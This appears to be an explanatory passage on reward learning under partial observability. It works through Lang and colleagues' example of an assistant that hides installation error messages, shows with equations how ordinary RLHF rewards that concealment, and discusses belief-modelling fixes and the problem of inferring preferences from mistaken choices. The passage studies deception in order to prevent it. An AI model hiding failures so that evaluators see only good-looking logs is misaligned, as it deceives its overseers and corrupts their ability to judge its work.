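Some evaluators make mistakes because they can't see everything a model did. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. Someone who sees a log without errors must guess whether there were none or the assistant hid them.

Let G be the true value of each possible outcome, and let B be a matrix in which each row gives the probabilities a person assigns to the outcomes after seeing a particular log. The person's estimate of each log's value is then BG, an average over the outcomes they consider possible. Lang and colleagues assume that the probability of preferring one log to another depends on the difference between these estimates. Unlimited comparisons then determine BG up to a constant. Ordinary RLHF treats BG as the true value, so the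 learned reward is in effect a human simulator and rewards the model for results that look good.

Suppose a working installation is worth 2 more than a visible failure, and a hidden failure is worth the same as a visible one. When people see a log without errors, they think there is an 80% chance that the installation worked and a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure, so they value this log 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 more than a log with an error. Ordinary RLHF would therefore give the assistant 1.6 more reward for hiding a failure than for showing it.

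A learner that knows people's beliefs can do better. Let a and b be the values of a working installation and a hidden failure, compared with a visible failure. The comparisons imply that

0.8a + 0.2b = 1.6.

The correct values, a = 2 and b = 0, satisfy this equation. The values a = 1.5 and b = 2 also satisfy it, but they would make hiding a failure better than installing the software. If another kind of log leaves people evenly divided between the two outcomes, it adds the equation 0.5a + 0.5b = 1, and only the correct values satisfy both equations.

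Lang and colleagues prove in general that if the beliefs are known, the comparisons determine G up to a constant and an "ambiguity", a set of changes to G that would leave every comparison the same. The ambiguity vanishes in some cases, but in others it is large enough to allow arbitrarily bad choices. The matrix B has much the same role as the transition matrix for noisy labels. If the learner doesn't know B, the two equations above have unknown coefficients as well as unknown values.

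*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) continues this work by training the reward model only on what the person saw, so that the reward model can't wrongly attribute the person's approval to hidden facts. It then uses a model of human beliefs to extend the learned values to complete records of what happened. One part of this belief model gives the features that a person believes are present after an observation, and the other gives the features that are present in the complete record. Errors in either part could lead to the wrong values, and the comparisons alone may not reveal these errors.

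### Preferences and mistakes

A learner has to separate what people value from how they choose, as well as from what they believe. Someone who always orders tea may prefer it to coffee, may prefer coffee and always choose badly, or may have no preference and order tea out of habit. Lang and colleagues summarise Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, as showing that a learner can't infer both how people choose and what they value without further assumptions. As the title indicates, preferring the simplest explanation is not enough.

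Someone who orders tea may prefer tea and choose what they prefer, or dislike tea and choose what they dislike. Noisy labels are ambiguous in the same way, because they stay the same if we swap the names of the true classes and adjust the flip rates to match. If we assume that people usually choose what they prefer, we can rule out the second explanation, but we still don't know how often they make mistakes.

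Verified labels can sometimes supply that measurement for questions of fact. Someone can open the vault, examine the diamond, and compare what they find with what observers said. Preferences are harder to check, because asking people what they want or watching them choose again produces more of the same kind of evidence, which may repeat the same mistakes.
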